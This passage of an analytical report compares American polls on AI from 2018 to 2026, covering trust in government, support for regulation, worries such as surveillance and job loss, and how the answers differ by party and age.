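The closest later evidence suggests a weak link between trust and support for AI. In a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, trust in institutions was significantly associated with opinions on whether AI is good for society, but the effects were small. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed Americans about possible harms from AI and found that general trust in science was among the main factors related to their concern. Both findings are closer to the research on food and nanotechnology than to Zhang and Dafoe's null result. However, neither finding is based on asking people how much they trust particular institutions with AI, and people who worry about AI don't necessarily oppose it.

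In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 national survey to measure Americans' trust in government and in AI companies. They wanted to explain support for regulating AI, which is different from support for AI. Someone who trusts the government might want more regulation because they want AI development to continue safely.

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, found that Americans supported some AI technologies more than they trusted them, partly because people fear missing out or expect later versions to be more trustworthy. This would help explain how 41 percent could support AI in 2018 with so little confidence in the institutions around it. The people with the most trust could still be the most supportive, so the finding doesn't rule out a correlation. Kreps and colleagues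 also asked about trust in the technology, which may differ from trust in the companies that make it.

Even a clear correlation between trust and support would not show which affects the other. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, ran an experiment on a nationally representative sample and found that Americans trusted police precincts, companies and hospitals less when these institutions used AI. People who dislike AI may therefore lose trust in an institution because it uses AI, which would produce a correlation even if trust had no effect on support.

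## Do later polls find the same worries and the same distrust?

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2018 survey came in late 2020. Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis (2021) adapted Zhang and Dafoe's questions for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of five countries that included 1,223 Americans. They asked about 12 of the 13 governance challenges, with some changes to wording and answer scales.

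The four challenges that people across the five countries thought most likely were the same as Americans' top four in 2018: surveillance, digital manipulation, data privacy and cyber attacks. All four scored between 59 and 61 percent, so their order means little. Americans had scored them between 66 and 69 percent in 2018. The lower scores don't show that worry had fallen, because the later figures include people in four other countries. Comparing the rankings is safer than comparing the levels, since the later survey's new answer scale should push all the scores in roughly the same direction.

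So the top worries stayed the same, at least until 2020. But a near-replication can have the same faults as the original. If the adapted descriptions also presented digital manipulation and cyber attacks as established facts, they may have raised those two scores again.

### Confidence in the government

In 2018, 27 percent of Americans had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in the federal government to manage AI. In late 2020, 17 percent had high confidence in it to develop and use AI, and another 30 percent had moderate confidence. Trust therefore fell by 10 points if only high confidence is counted, but rose by 20 if moderate confidence is included. Chance doesn't explain either difference, since the margin of error on each is only about 4 points.

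The different answer choices might explain why the total was 27 percent in 2018 and 47 percent in 2020. In 2018, people who were lukewarm about the government had to choose between "a fair amount" and "not too much", and about 28 percent chose "not too much". Some of them might have called their confidence moderate if they had had that option. If all of them had, the 2018 total would have been 55 percent. The 2020 total is between 27 and 55 percent, so opinion may not have changed.

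The task also differs, since "develop and use" is closer to Zhang and Dafoe's question about developing AI. The closest institution in that question was the "US civilian government". Thirty percent were confident in it and about 32 percent answered "not too much", so the range is 30 to 62 percent, depending on how many of the second group are counted. The 2020 figure falls within this range too.

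Gillespie and Lockey returned to the subject with a larger team between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, surveying 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,000 in each. According to TechRepublic's *State of AI in America*, a news article that gives some of the US results, 43 percent of Americans had low confidence in the government to develop and use AI. The 2020 figure was at most 53 percent, because 47 percent had moderate or high confidence. Low confidence may have fallen by up to 10 points, or not at all if one in ten people in 2020 had no opinion. Donald Trump was president during the 2018 and 2020 interviews and Joe Biden during the later ones, and Americans tend to trust the government more when their own party holds the White House.

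The order of institutions is easier to compare, because everyone in a survey answers on the same scale. TechRepublic reports that Americans in the 2024–25 survey preferred universities, research institutions, healthcare providers and big tech companies to the government. In 2018, university researchers and tech companies also ranked well above the civilian government as developers of AI. That part of Zhang and Dafoe's ranking seems to have held, although healthcare providers were not on their list.

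### Wanting regulation without trusting the regulator

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people internationally typically preferred regulation by national governments, or by government and industry together, to either industry self-regulation or an independent AI regulator. Still, majorities in almost every country endorsed every form of regulation they were asked about.

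Clear majorities in all 47 countries, including the United States, supported international law. Yet in 2018 only 29 percent of Americans had confidence in the United Nations to manage AI, and 28 percent in international organizations. The two results are compatible, because a person can want countries to agree on rules and still doubt that the UN would manage them well.

TechRepublic reports that 72 percent of Americans think "more regulation is needed" and 29 percent consider current regulation sufficient for AI safety. The word "more" may overstate the finding. In their results for all countries, Gillespie and colleagues report that 70 percent of people believed AI regulation "is required", while 43 percent thought their country's existing laws were sufficient. Those shares add up to 113 percent, so at least 13 percent of people must have wanted regulation and thought they already had enough.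 The low 29 percent figure is therefore better evidence that Americans want new rules than the 72 percent figure is.

These results cannot be compared directly with the 82 percent who agreed in 2018 that AI or robots "require careful management", because agreeing to regulation is a bigger commitment. Nearly three-quarters of Americans still supported regulation, and 85 percent wanted laws and other action specifically against AI-generated misinformation. 81 percent said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if laws and policies were in place. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, but this answer suggests that many Americans connect trust in AI with the institutions around it, as Zhang and Dafoe had expected.

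### The mood in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, and President Trump was resisting one for fear of losing ground to China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a joint research center of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The respondents came from a probability-based panel, whose members NORC selects at random, not from volunteers. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of the 2018 sample. The margin of error is 2.9 points.

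The table lists its results beside the earlier ones. The questions differ too much for any two rows from different years to show a trend on their own.

| Date | Survey and US sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe; 2,000 adults from a volunteer online panel, matched to census data | Support for developing AI | 41% support, 22% oppose |
| June 2018 | Same | AI or robots "require careful management" | 82% agree |
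| June 2018 | Same; about 770 ratings | Confidence in the federal government to manage AI | 27% "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
| Late 2020 | Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis; 1,223 adults | Confidence in the federal government to develop and use AI | 17% high, 30% moderate |
| Nov. 2024 to Jan. 2025 | Gillespie and colleagues, US figures from TechRepublic; at least 1,000 adults online | Confidence in the government to develop and use AI | 43% low |
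| Nov. 2024 to Jan. 2025 | Same | Need for regulation | 72% say it is needed |
| Nov. 2024 to Jan. 2025 | Same | Current regulation sufficient for AI safety | 29% agree |
| Sept. 2026 | AP-NORC; 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Sept. 2026 | Same | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
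| Sept. 2026 | Same | Party trusted to do a better job on AI | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |

Sixty-four percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, eight times the share who thought it was developing too slowly. Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about pace, and someone can support developing AI while wanting it to go more slowly, so this result doesn't by itself contradict the 41 percent who supported AI in 2018. But Our World in Data, a research website, reached a broader conclusion in a November 2026 article, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. In 2018, supporters outnumbered opponents by almost two to one. The makeup of the panel and the examples of AI on the questionnaire may explain some of that lead, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Of the 2018 results, general support for AI is the most likely to have changed.

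### Are the worries still the same?

About eight in ten adults in the 2026 poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. In 2018, only 56 percent rated value alignment "very important", and 54 percent gave technological unemployment that rating.

The increase is less impressive than it looks because the two polls worded their questions and answers differently. "Very important" was the top answer in 2018, but AP-NORC also offered "extremely important", which makes "very" an easier choice. The 2018 item on unemployment also included a guaranteed standard of living, which "protecting U.S. workers" does not. The AP-NORC poll also can't show that jobs have overtaken data privacy or surveillance as a concern, because neither is among the priorities it reports.

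The questions about China are an even worse match. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that slightly under half of adults thought competing with China was highly important. In 2018, 56 percent thought it very important to deal with a US-China arms race in AI. Someone who feared that race might well reject competition as a goal, so the lower figure doesn't mean that concern about China has declined.

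Of the four problems that Americans rated most likely in 2018, digital manipulation has the clearest later US evidence. In the 2024–25 survey, 52 percent of Americans worried that AI-generated content was manipulating elections, compared with an average of 64 percent across all 47 countries.

The list of concerns has also grown. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it highly important for the government to minimize environmental harm, and Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers had become an issue in major political races. Gillespie and colleagues list harms that include loss of human contact, dependence on AI, and loss of skills. None of these concerns was among Zhang and Dafoe's 13 challenges, so we can't tell from their survey whether Americans already had them in 2018.

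Old and new concerns can also overlap. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate and taking his job. The 2018 questionnaire presented self-driving trucks as a safety problem and covered lost jobs in a separate item.

### Party and age

In September 2026, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The 22-point gap may partly reflect opinions of Trump, who opposed slowing AI development. The parties also differed on environmental harm and competition with other countries, but hardly differed on human control, protecting workers or promoting innovation. The 2018 survey did not ask about pace, so it is unclear whether the gap on that question, the largest of these, is new.

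Political distrust was widespread, but it differed from the distrust that Zhang and Dafoe measured. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and the largest group trusted neither party to do a good job. People can disapprove of a president without doubting that federal agencies could manage AI. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, distrusted Trump on AI because she wanted the government to do more. She complained to the Associated Press that he was letting companies do whatever they wanted.

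Later polling supports the age pattern in part. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger people and those with a university education were more likely to use, trust and accept AI. This fits the 2018 finding that older Americans and people without degrees were less keen on developing it, although the later result covers 47 countries. Zhang and Dafoe's most striking age gap was in how important people thought it was to manage AI's problems. Trust in AI systems is a poor measure of that, because a person can use AI every day and still think its problems need careful handling. A new survey would also have to separate age from generation, since the oldest people in Zhang and Dafoe's under-38 group are now in their mid-forties.
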